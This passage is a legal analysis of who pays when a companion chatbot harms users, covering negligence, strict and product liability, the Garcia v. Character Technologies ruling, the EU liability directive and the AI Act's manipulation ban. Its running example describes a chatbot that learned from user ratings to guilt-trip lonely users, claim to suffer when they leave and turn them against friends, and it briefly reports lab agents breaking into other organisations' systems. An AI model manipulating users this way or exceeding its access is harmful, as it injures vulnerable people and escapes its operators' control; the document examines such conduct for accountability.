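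A defender of the negligence rule can say this is the right result. The company did what it should have, further precautions would have cost more than they saved, and 980,000 other users benefit from the chatbot. Making the company pay might lead it to withdraw a service that does more good than harm.

But the four people did nothing wrong either, and the company earns money from the service that hurt them. Negligence law also gives the company no reason to consider how many susceptible people it recruits. If it advertises to lonely people and doubles the number using its service to 40,000 while taking the same care, the harm doubles to $16 million and the company pays none of it. A court could call the advertising careless, but judges seldom ask whether a business should have served fewer customers. To make a careful company pay for these injuries, the law will need a ground other than fault.

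## Liability without fault

If strict liability applied to the companion company, it would have to compensate the four people whom its precautions failed to protect. They would not need to show what anybody at the company intended, knew or should have done. They would still have to prove injury and causation, along with something that takes the place of fault:

| Ground of liability | What the claimant proves instead of fault | The companion chatbot |
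|---|---|---|
| Defective products | The defendant supplied a product, and it was defective | Depends on how the court defines a product and a defect |
| Abnormally dangerous activities | The activity is uncommon and highly dangerous even with reasonable care | Very unlikely to qualify |
| Vicarious liability | Someone whose acts count as the company's committed a wrong | Needs a change in the law, since a chatbot is not an employee |

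### Abnormally dangerous activities

A contractor who blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the damage to his neighbours' houses, however carefully he works. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, limits this rule to activities that are not in common use and that carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

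The companion chatbot meets none of the conditions. With the precautions in place, it seriously harms four users in a million, the harm is psychological, and talking to a chatbot is now common. The law professors Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that AI in general qualifies, because it may be unreasonable not to use AI in some fields, such as driving if self-driving cars become safer than human drivers. A court might be stricter about an AI system that runs a chemical plant, but largely because the plant itself is dangerous.

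### When a design is defective

A bottler whose cracked bottle explodes in a customer's hand is liable even if it inspected every bottle with all possible care. The customer only has to show that this bottle differed from the ones the company meant to make. American lawyers call this a manufacturing defect, and liability for it is strict.

A product with a design defect was made as the company intended, so a court must decide whether the design itself was acceptable. Under the *Restatement*'s test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Courts usually weigh the cost of the alternative against the injuries it would have prevented, much as they do in a negligence case.

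On the earlier figures, the chatbot is defective if the company skips its precautions, because testing it and dropping the ratings would cost less than the harm they would prevent. If the company takes those precautions, the four remaining victims would have to identify a further change worth its cost. The only candidate so far, paying counsellors to review conversations, would cost more than it saved, so the victims would get nothing, as they would in negligence. Claimants are still better off than in negligence in one respect. The trial is about the chatbot rather than the people who made it, so it matters less that the complaints never reached the executive.

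Some states are more generous to claimants. In 2015 Florida's Supreme Court declined to require an alternative design and kept the test of whether a product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Few users would expect a companion app to tell them that their friends don't understand them, so all four victims might win there. In California, a claimant can rely on consumers' expectations or show that the design caused her injury, in which case the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

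A claimant could also argue that learned manipulation is a manufacturing defect. OpenAI's published rules discouraged sycophancy, so the GPT-4o update arguably departed from what the company meant to make, much as a cracked bottle departs from its design. But courts have mostly used this category for individual faulty units, and OpenAI gave the same model to everyone. The argument would also favour companies that never wrote down how their chatbots should behave.

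### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

This assumes that a chatbot is a product, a main point of dispute in the lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer, the teenager in Hilbert's "come home" example. He was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, in April 2023. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he was addicted within a couple of months and withdrew from his family and his basketball team. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with a character based on *Game of Thrones*. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

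In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' requests to dismiss the case. At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, for example when a mother blamed a video game for inspiring the player who stabbed her son. But a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver, because the complaint was about the app distracting the driver, not about any idea in it. Conway likewise let Garcia sue over design choices, such as the failure to check users' ages and the decision to have characters stammer and pretend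 to type, but not over the "ideas or expressions within the app".

Conway acknowledged that the conversations themselves may have harmed Sewell, but reasoned that they were possible only because of the alleged design defects. That reasoning could apply broadly, since everything a chatbot writes depends on some design choice. It would help a claimant against the companion company, who could sue over the decision to train on ratings and treat the guilt trips as a result of that defect.

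The defendants also argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech barred the whole suit. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but said it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She relied on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Barrett contrasted an algorithm that carries out its owner's decision to exclude a message with an AI tool that itself determines what to remove. At this stage of the case, Character.AI's output seemed to her more like the AI tool's decisions. The free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis "cursory" on its page about *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

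The companies' position is awkward because, to avoid blame, they say that nobody chose the words, but saying that the output expresses somebody's message helps them claim protection for speech.

Google also had to stay in the case. Garcia alleged that engineers had first built the underlying model at Google, and that Google later supplied the computing power. Conway held that this could make Google liable as the maker of a defective component, which requires no fault. The claim that Google had aided Character Technologies required actual knowledge, and Conway thought Garcia could plausibly infer it from Google's internal research into the model's dangers. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* notes that the court could not yet consider evidence of any steps Google had since taken to correct the problems. The claim for intentional infliction of emotional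 distress failed.

In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle the case before it reached a jury, along with suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms not disclosed in the court documents (Associated Press, 2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or ask to reopen it. Conway's order remains a useful precedent for getting past the first stage of a lawsuit, but other judges do not have to follow it, and nobody has had to prove at trial that Character.AI was defective.

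### Treating the chatbot as part of the company

Many harmful algorithms would fall outside product liability even under Conway's approach. Diamantis (2021) points out in *Algorithms Acting Badly* that a bank that builds software to decide who gets a loan does not sell the software to anyone. He adds that product liability generally protects only users and consumers. His second point is too pessimistic, at least for Florida, whose courts extended product liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976 and noted that every other state to face the question had done the same.

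Diamantis would change what counts as an act of the company. Employers are liable for what their employees do on the job because they control them and benefit from their work, and he would treat an algorithm as part of the company when both conditions hold. A company controls an algorithm if it can, for example, design, monitor, modify, override or shut it down. Requiring both conditions limits the rule. A firm that relies on Google's search engine benefits greatly from it but does not control it, so the firm would not be liable for Google's mistakes. A social-media company controls its platform but would not be liable for a user's crime there if it did not profit from the crime.

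The companion company easily meets both conditions. It trains the chatbot, can switch it off at any time, and makes its money from it. The guilt trips would therefore count as the company's own conduct.

That alone would not make the company liable. An employer pays for an employee's wrongs even when the employer is not at fault, but the employee must have committed a wrong, and Diamantis's test covers only acts, not states of mind. A court would need a way to decide when a chatbot has behaved wrongfully. The court could ask whether a paid human companion who said the same things to lonely clients would have been careless. If so, the company would have to pay all four remaining victims, just as a bus company pays for harm caused by a careless driver even if it trained the driver well. This is probably the most natural way to get from existing law to strict liability for chatbots, but a legislature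 or an appeals court would have to make that change.

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and got none of them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, he alleges that the software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 the judge ruled only that he could proceed with his claim, not that anyone had discriminated against him. The case is sometimes cited as if the court had gone further. Hilbert, for example, wrongly writes that the company "was held liable as a principal". In the judge's reasoning, the agent was Workday itself, because employers had allegedly given the company the job of rejecting applicants. The ruling may help people sue a company that does its customers' work for them, but it doesn't make software anyone's agent or employee.

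The broader idea, which lawyers call enterprise liability, is that a business should bear the losses its activities typically cause, because it profits from those activities and is best placed to manage them. *Corporate Liability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Xie, 2026) applies this idea to AI by tying responsibility to an institution's capacity to manage systemic risk.

### The new European rules

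The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles several of these questions and replaces a product liability law from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text implied a start one day later, but a correction has since changed it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*.

Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs on the customer's device or online as a service, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) adds that the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. But information is not a product, so a version of the American dispute about words could return. In a case the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2021, a newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice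 did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company might likewise say that its chatbot only gives bad advice. The companion chatbot's victims could reply that their complaint is about how the software behaves towards particular users, which is much less like a misprint.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its ability to keep learning after release and the needs of its intended users, who in this case include lonely people. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. So a company can't defend itself just by showing that nobody designed the manipulation.

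A manufacturer is usually not liable for a defect that arose after it released the product, but it can be liable if the defect comes from software updates under its control. Each retraining of the companion chatbot on users' ratings could therefore create new liability. The preamble treats an AI system as newly placed on the market if continued learning changes it substantially, so some chatbots released before December 2026 may come under the new rules later.

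The directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, so most of the 20,000 susceptible users would again get nothing.

Claimants also get help with proof. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, with some protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If the product was defective and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must presume that the defect caused it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

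These rules would matter a lot in the companion case. Even with the precautions, 64 of the 20,000 susceptible users would have a breakdown. The chatbot would have caused only four of these, since the other 60 would have happened anyway. Without more evidence, each claimant would have about a 6% chance of being one of the four, so all 64 would lose. If the court instead presumed causation for all of them and the company could not rebut it in any case, the company would pay $128 million for $8 million of harm. A careful court would avoid both results by requiring the company to produce each person's conversations. Businesses are still worried, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that one business group has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions.

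The directive also contains a development-risk defence. A company is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge, when it released the product or while the product was under its control, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so it doesn't matter that the companion company's executive had not read the research. The defence might have helped the maker of a companion chatbot in 2020, but it is unlikely to help one now, because researchers have described the problem and comparing conversations would reveal it. The defence makes the regime less than fully strict, because some unforeseeable harms go uncompensated, although member states may keep existing national rules that exclude it.

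Each member state has to write the directive into its own law. LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) reports that, as of August 2026, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so, and eight others, including Germany and the Netherlands, had published bills. National laws already differ on compensation for non-material damage, such as distress. In countries that miss the deadline, a victim generally can't sue a company under the directive itself and has to rely on the older national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

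In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion measure, the AI Liability Directive, for cases that do depend on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A European who sues a chatbot company for negligence therefore still depends on national rules of proof. Claimants who have the choice will probably sue over a defective product instead, because they can then use the new presumptions.

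### Whether to launch at all

Compensation is one argument for strict liability. Another is that, unlike negligence, it gives a careful company a reason to consider whether to offer a service at all, and to how many people. The economist Steven Shavell set out this activity-level argument in 1980.

Suppose that launching the chatbot is worth $21 million to the company before it pays for precautions or injuries. If it launches with the precautions, the results are as follows:

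| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the launch to the company | $21 million | $21 million |
| Precautions | −$15 million | −$15 million |
| Compensation for the four victims | $0 | −$8 million |
| Company's gain or loss | +$6 million | −$2 million |
| Victims' uncompensated losses | −$8 million | $0 |

Under negligence, the company launches because it gains $6 million, even though its victims lose $8 million. Under strict liability, it would have to compensate them and would lose $2 million, so it does not launch. Skipping the precautions would not help, because it would then owe $40 million. Launching causes a combined loss of $2 million under either rule, but only strict liability makes the company take that loss into account.

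These sums leave out the benefit to users. If the million users value the chatbot at an average of $2 more than they pay for it, that benefit cancels the $2 million loss, and if they value it at $10 more, keeping it off the market does considerable damage. The company might cover the cost of the injuries by raising its price by a little over $2 per user, which is easy enough if users pay $100 a year but harder if the service and its rivals are free. The sums also leave out the other susceptible users' uncompensated losses, which count against launching.

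Diamantis thinks strict liability for algorithms would slow innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage to foreign competitors. This worry is reasonable for products whose benefits go mostly to people other than the maker. It is weaker for a companion app, because the company could raise the price to cover the harm the app does. If users won't pay an extra $2 for that, the app may not be worth much to them.

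Strict liability also deters only to the extent that victims win. If only two of the four would sue successfully, the company would pay $4 million and keep $2 million, so it launches after all.

Abbott and Sarch suggest a compensation fund as one alternative. Vaccines occasionally cause serious injury, and the United States pays the victims from a tax on vaccines without asking whether anybody was at fault. A similar levy of $8 per user would compensate the companion chatbot's four victims without making the company defend lawsuits. However, a flat levy would charge a careless rival the same $8 although its chatbot seriously harms 20 users in a million. A fund therefore needs either higher rates for more dangerous products or a regulator that requires precautions.

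### Paying without being blamed

A court that orders a company to pay under strict liability decides who should bear the loss without deciding whether anyone did wrong. This seems right for the four people injured despite good precautions, since there may be no wrong to find. But the 20 people injured by a careless company may want a court to say that the company should not have treated them that way, as well as to award them money. A company might also come to regard compensation as a running cost. If manipulation earned it $50 million, it could pay its victims $40 million and continue manipulating people.

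One reply is that once the companion company has compensated several people for the same pattern of messages, its executive can hardly say she didn't know what the chatbot does. If she leaves it running unchanged, claimants can seek punitive damages and prosecutors can argue recklessness. Strict liability assigns no blame for the early injuries, but it can produce evidence for blaming the company later. If the company kept a settlement undisclosed, it would still know about the problem, but the next victim would have much less evidence.

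Another option is to make causing the harm a crime without requiring a guilty mind. Abbott and Sarch consider this for cases where an AI system does something that would be criminal if a person did it, but no identifiable person is culpable. Their opening example is a program that artists gave $100 in bitcoin each week to shop online. Swiss police seized it in 2015 after it bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport.

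The main objection comes from the philosopher Antony Duff, who argues that strict criminal liability unjustly censures innocent people as wrongdoers. The objection is powerful because a criminal conviction is supposed to mean that the offender deserves condemnation. If courts convicted companies without looking for fault, the public could learn very little from a conviction about whether a company had behaved badly.

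Abbott and Sarch point out that the objection is much weaker if the defendant is the AI system itself, since they see no reason to think that a machine can suffer that injustice. They accept that punishing a system might satisfy victims, and that deleting it or restricting its use would deter developers by costing them money. But legislators would have to make the system a legal person and find a way to treat its actions as voluntary. People might then attribute still more humanity to it, which would be a poor remedy for a chatbot that harmed users by seeming to need them. Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing AI is not justified, because smaller changes to the law could achieve much the same benefits.

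Abbott and Sarch prefer to designate a "Responsible Person" for each system. For a commercial product, this would be the manufacturer or supplier by default. The law would give that person supervisory duties, and neglecting them could be a crime. A company that chose an individual would have to choose an executive, so that it couldn't set up a junior employee to take the blame. Abbott and Sarch also discuss strict criminal liability for the Responsible Person, perhaps limited to fines, but they have "serious reservations" about it and would keep it as a last resort.

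The negligence version would fit the companion company's case well. If the executive had a legal duty to find out how the chatbot treats vulnerable users, she could not defend herself by saying that the complaints went to another office, because arranging to receive them would be part of her job. Unlike strict liability, this would blame her for her own failure. It would not compensate the four victims of a careful company, so legislators would need a civil remedy as well. They would also have to decide how much checking the duty required.

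## The "objective or effect" test in the EU ban on manipulative AI

Courts mostly apply negligence and strict liability after an injury, when a victim sues. The EU AI Act lets a public authority act earlier. Article 5 bans certain AI practices, and its first two bans, which concern manipulation, have applied since 2 February 2025. An authority that finds a breach can fine the company and order it to withdraw the system, even if no victim comes forward.

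### The four conditions

According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), Article 5(1)(a) applies only if four conditions hold together:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques, purposefully manipulative techniques or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. This means that they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
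4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link running from the technique through the behaviour to the harm.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to their age, disability or "specific social or economic situation". It contains the same "objective or effect" test and the same condition about harm. But it omits the word "purposefully", and an authority does not have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. According to the Commission, this is because children and other vulnerable people have less of that ability to begin with.

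Both bans apply to providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and to deployers, who use it professionally. Someone who chats with a companion app for personal use is neither. The bans also cover providers of general-purpose chatbots, and the Commission expects them to build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against reasonably foreseeable manipulation.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the 7% figure applies once turnover passes €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures.

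### From "in order to" to "objective, or the effect"

The ban that the Commission proposed in April 2021 was much narrower. It covered only subliminal techniques, and only if a system used them "in order to" materially distort someone's behaviour. The proposal's preamble also referred to an "intention" to distort. A company whose chatbot had learned to manipulate people could have replied that it didn't intend this. The companion company would not have needed that defence, because its users can read the guilt-tripping messages, so the technique isn't subliminal.

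The EU's two legislative bodies both widened the text. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, replaced "in order to" with wording that covered either an objective or an effect. The European Parliament adopted similar wording in June 2023 and extended the ban on subliminal techniques to cover "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. The final Act of 2024 kept both changes. Parliament thus added "purposefully" while broadening the ban, although the word now gives companies their best argument for reading the ban narrowly.

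The phrase "object or effect" was already familiar from EU competition law, which prohibits agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Courts treat the two as alternatives. If rival cement makers agree to fix prices, the object is enough, and the regulator doesn't have to show that prices rose. If a brewery requires a pub to buy only its beer, the agreement may be harmless, so the regulator has to assess its effect by comparing the market with what it would have been like without the agreement. The EU's Court of Justice determines an agreement's object from its terms, aims and context. The parties' private intentions can be evidence, but the regulator doesn't have to prove them.

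An authority could look for an AI system's objective in the same way, by examining how the company set up the training rather than what the staff were thinking. But while an agreement to fix prices is illegal even if it fails, a chatbot with a manipulative objective breaks Article 5 only if it also causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Much of the third condition comes from consumer law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 defines material distortion in almost the same words, and covers practices that distort the average consumer's behaviour or are "likely to" do so. The Commission points out that a regulator enforcing the directive does not have to prove that a practice changed any consumer's behaviour, only that it could have.

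The directive does not require intent either. In a 2015 case, a Hungarian cable company had told a customer the wrong end date for his billing period, and he had to pay for extra days. The Court of Justice held that it did not matter that the mistake was honest or that it affected only one person. Taking care is not always a defence. In a 2013 case, an Austrian travel agency had advertised exclusive access to certain hotels, which had promised it exclusivity but then broke their promises. The Court held that if the advertisement was misleading, the agency's diligence made no difference.

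### How the Commission reads the ban

The European Commission published its guidelines in February 2025 to help companies and national authorities apply Article 5. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

The Commission reads "purposefully manipulative" to cover techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, and says in paragraph 69 that the ban applies even if no human intended the manipulation. A system might learn to manipulate because its training data contain many examples of it, and the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues on this point. It might also learn because manipulative techniques can "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is how the companion chatbot learned its guilt trips. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, agrees in its *Vejledning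 om forbud mod AI, der anvender skadelige manipulerende teknikker* (2025) that a system may develop such techniques over time and that the operator need not have intended it to.

The objective can also belong to the system itself. In paragraph 82 the Commission relies on the Act's definition of an AI system, which includes systems with implicit objectives that nobody programmed. The Commission distinguishes such an objective from the system's "intended purpose", the use the provider describes in its instructions and advertising. So the companion company could not defend itself by showing that it had always marketed the chatbot as emotional support.

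A company's intent to distort people's behaviour is enough to meet the third condition, but under paragraph 83 it isn't necessary. An authority can rely on the effect alone, even before it has happened, if there is enough evidence that it is likely. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that its provider built to encourage healthy habits. If the chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise without rest or water, and one can reasonably expect some of them to have a heart attack, the ban applies even though the provider didn't intend this.

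But precautions matter at three points in the analysis. Paragraph 69 excludes manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate measures where significant harm is reasonably likely. In the example of the well-being chatbot, the Commission treats the ban as applying both because the chatbot can distort behaviour harmfully and because the provider has not taken appropriate measures. Under paragraph 94, an authority deciding whether harm was reasonably likely should consider whether the company could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it.

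The Commission suggests measures such as telling users how the system works, giving them control over it and following industry standards. The Commission also excludes harm that comes from outside the system. For example, a provider that has tested its chatbot and reduced the risk of manipulation may be unable to foresee that events in a user's own life will make them depressed.

### Whether precautions should excuse a manipulative system

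A company accused under Article 5(1)(a) would probably start with the word "purposefully". It could argue that a technique can't be purposefully manipulative unless somebody had that purpose, and that nobody did. On this reading, "effect" would still cover a company that deliberately used guilt trips to sell subscriptions without aiming to impair anyone's judgment. The Danish version of the Act helps the company a little, because it uses the word *bevidst*, which usually means deliberate or conscious, and all the official language versions have equal authority. The Danish agency nonetheless reads it as the Commission does.

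Under Recital 29 of the Act's preamble, a provider need not intend to cause significant harm, but the recital does not directly address whether anybody must intend to manipulate. The company can also quote the Commission, which accepts that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the highest fines.

The authority's argument is more convincing. Removing "in order to" would have achieved little if the word "purposefully" still required intent. Legislators also defined AI systems as able to pursue implicit objectives, so a technique can have an objective that no employee shares.

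An authority may be able to avoid the dispute. The Commission treats deceptive techniques as a separate category to which "purposefully" does not apply, and describes them as presenting false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people. The companion chatbot tells users that it suffers when they leave. If that is false, as most people would assume, the authority can call the technique deceptive without showing a purpose.

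The Commission's treatment of precautions is harder to assess, because Article 5(1)(a) does not mention them. The recital mentions foreseeability only for factors external to the AI system, such as events in a user's life, whereas what a chatbot has learned in training is internal to it. The Commission asks whether the provider could have foreseen the harm and took appropriate measures, which brings something close to a negligence test into a ban that legislators had rewritten to cover effects.

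There is a good case for this limit. A chatbot that talks to a million people will occasionally say something manipulative, and sometimes somebody will be badly hurt. If that alone broke the law, nobody could lawfully offer a chatbot, however careful they were. This would be harsher than strict liability, under which a careful company can compensate its victims and stay in business. Providers also have to decide whether a system is lawful before they release it, when they can only estimate its effects, so it makes sense to judge them by what they could have known. Without such a limit, a company could be fined 7% of its turnover for something it had no way to prevent.

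Critics can answer that a ban on dangerous products should depend on the product. A chatbot that drives people to breakdowns is no safer because its maker ran sensible tests, and an authority should be able to take it off the market. The 2013 ruling on the travel agency shows that EU law can prohibit a practice because of its effect on consumers, even if the trader was careful. The Commission's approach also makes enforcement harder, because an authority has to investigate the company's precautions as well as the chatbot, and the company holds most of the evidence.

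Much of the conflict disappears if precautions affect whether a system is lawful only to the extent that they work. Effective safeguards make harm less likely, and an authority can take that into account under the words "reasonably likely" without adding anything to the text. Safeguards that don't work would not make a harmful chatbot lawful, but they would be a strong reason not to fine the company. The Commission goes further by letting appropriate measures excuse incidental manipulation even when they fail, though the Court of Justice would be free to disagree.

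It is also unclear what "merely incidental" means. The most sensible reading is that the system manipulates people now and then but not as a stable pattern. On that reading, the phrase would cover a chatbot that once tells a user "don't go", but not one that says it every evening to the people it works on. The phrase can't just mean that nobody intended the manipulation, because the same paragraph says that the ban covers unintended manipulation. It also can't mean that the manipulation came from training data rather than from the reward signal, because the Commission lists both as ways a system can fall under the ban.

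### How fault returns in the fine

Fault affects the size of the fine. Under Article 99(7), the authority must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent, along with how serious it was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, what technical and organisational measures the company had in place, whether the company reported the problem itself, and what it did to reduce the harm.

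It is less clear whether an authority can fine a company that was not at fault at all. The closest guidance comes from a data-protection case. In 2019 the Berlin data-protection authority fined Deutsche Wohnen, a large property company, about €14.5 million, mainly for keeping tenants' personal data longer than necessary. A Berlin court ended the proceedings because, under German law, an authority could fine a company only for a wrong attributable to an identified person, such as a manager.

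In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected that requirement. It held that a company is responsible for breaches by anyone acting in the course of its business and on its behalf. The authority does not have to name the person, or show that management committed the breach or knew about it. But the Court held that an authority can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach. A breach counts as intentional or negligent if the company could not have been unaware that its conduct infringed the rules, whether or not it realised this.

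This falls between the rules described in earlier sections. The authority can ask whether the company as a whole was careless. It does not have to find one guilty employee, as *respondeat superior* requires, or work out what the staff knew collectively. At the companion company, the executive's ignorance of the complaints would be no defence if a company that received them should have acted on them.

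The Court required fault partly because of the list of factors for setting fines in the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. That list includes whether the breach was intentional or negligent, and nothing in it suggests that an authority can fine a company without fault. The AI Act's list includes the same factor, so a company could argue that fines under the Act also require fault. That argument may fail, because the GDPR itself sets the conditions for fines, while the AI Act leaves many of the rules on penalties to member states. A member state might also use that freedom to keep a requirement to identify a guilty person, although the Act requires penalties to be effective.

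If the Court carried its reasoning over, the case for letting precautions excuse a breach would be weaker, because a careful company would already be safe from fines and could at worst be ordered to fix or withdraw the system.

Competition law already works this way. An agreement can be illegal because of its effect alone, but the Commission can fine the companies involved only if they acted intentionally or negligently.

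### Texas and American consumer law

Texas, unlike the EU, requires intent. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. The first version of the bill borrowed heavily from the European ban, but legislators replaced it with this narrower text.

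The companion company would face little risk under the Texas statute. Its chatbot encourages people to stay and to distrust their friends, neither of which is on the statute's list. Even if the chatbot had encouraged self-harm, the state would have to show that somebody at the company intended that. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the statute, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. A company also has a defence if it discovers the violation through its own testing, which encourages testing more directly than the European ban does.

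American consumer law is much closer to the European test. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices without having to prove intent. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

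In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court applied the unfairness rule to a website that let people create and send cheques without properly checking that they controlled the bank accounts. Fraudsters used it to draw on other people's accounts. The company did not intend to help them, but the court held it responsible because its system had produced and delivered the cheques. The FTC could make a similar argument about a chatbot that learned to exploit lonely people.

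In America, the companion company could argue that the benefits to its other 980,000 users outweigh the injuries, a defence that the wording of the European ban does not offer. This argument would be hard to accept while the company could still prevent most of the injuries at reasonable cost, but it might succeed once the company had taken precautions.

Fault also matters at the penalty stage in the United States. The FTC generally can't obtain a civil penalty for a first breach of the general ban. A court can penalize a company for breaking one of the agency's specific rules only if the company knew that the rule prohibited its conduct, or if the circumstances imply that it knew. Florida's consumer statute has a similar structure.

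### Enforcement so far

There appears to be no published decision under Article 5(1)(a) as of early December 2026, and the Court of Justice has not interpreted it.

National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing Article 5. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone. If a case crosses borders, the Commission can decide whether the practice is prohibited, so that one country does not ban what another allows. In Denmark the digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, enforces both manipulation bans, according to its *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. It announced the end of its first inspections for prohibited practices, which included the telemarketing industry, in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026).

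The best-known investigations under the Act concern security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models, not manipulation. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office has sent requests for information on these subjects. The recipients include OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). The requests rely on the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

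Manipulation cases may be slow to arrive because they are hard to prove. The Danish agency wants it to be clearly more likely than not that the person would have decided differently without the system's influence. It also warns that if nobody has yet been harmed, it will be hard to show that harm is reasonably likely, and it expects this to take a good deal of evidence.

National authorities may also disagree with the Commission about what counts as an effect. The Commission says that a system need only be capable of distorting behaviour, while the Danish agency describes the condition as met when a system has already done so. If other authorities take the Danish view, they will find it hard to stop a manipulative chatbot before it has changed anyone's behaviour, unless they can prove that its objective was to distort behaviour.

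### The companion chatbot under the ban

The companion company is a provider, and it has put its chatbot on the market. Whether it has broken Article 5(1)(a) depends on the other three conditions:

| Condition | Without safeguards | After testing and dropping the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Met on the Commission's reading | Doubtful, since the remaining manipulation may be "merely incidental" |
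| Objective or effect of distorting behaviour | Met | Probably still met for a few users |
| Significant harm | Met, with 20 people seriously harmed | Met on a literal reading, with four people seriously harmed |

If the company has no safeguards, the case against it is strong. The chatbot's guilt trips match one of the Commission's examples, and the chatbot uses them systematically on the people who respond to them. The Commission normally looks at the effect on an average member of the targeted group, but it allows an authority to consider particular individuals when a system tailors its manipulation to them.

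The company might say that significant harm was never "reasonably likely", because the system caused breakdowns in only 20 of the 20,000 susceptible users, or 0.1%. That would be a reasonable argument before release, but it fails after the breakdowns because the ban also applies to a system that *causes* significant harm. The authority would not need to identify the 20 people. If it knew that about 60 of these users would have had breakdowns anyway, it could point to the 80 who did. Chance would typically move the expected 60 up or down by about eight, so an excess of 20 is good evidence that something was wrong.

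The authority might also count the harm to the other 19,980 susceptible users, most of whom would get nothing from a court. The Commission says that psychological harm can build up over time and that the number of people affected is relevant. One of its examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, which can lead to suicidal behaviour. It says a companion app that is engaging but isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency is lawful. The Danish agency says harm can be significant if many people need psychological help, even if none needs psychiatric treatment.

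Article 5(1)(b) doesn't contain the word "purposefully", which might make it easier to use. But the Commission says loneliness is not a "specific social or economic situation", because anyone can be lonely. Article 5(1)(b) would protect users whom the chatbot exploits because they are children, elderly people or disabled people, who could include people with long-term mental illness. A lonely but healthy 40-year-old who has just moved to a new city would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

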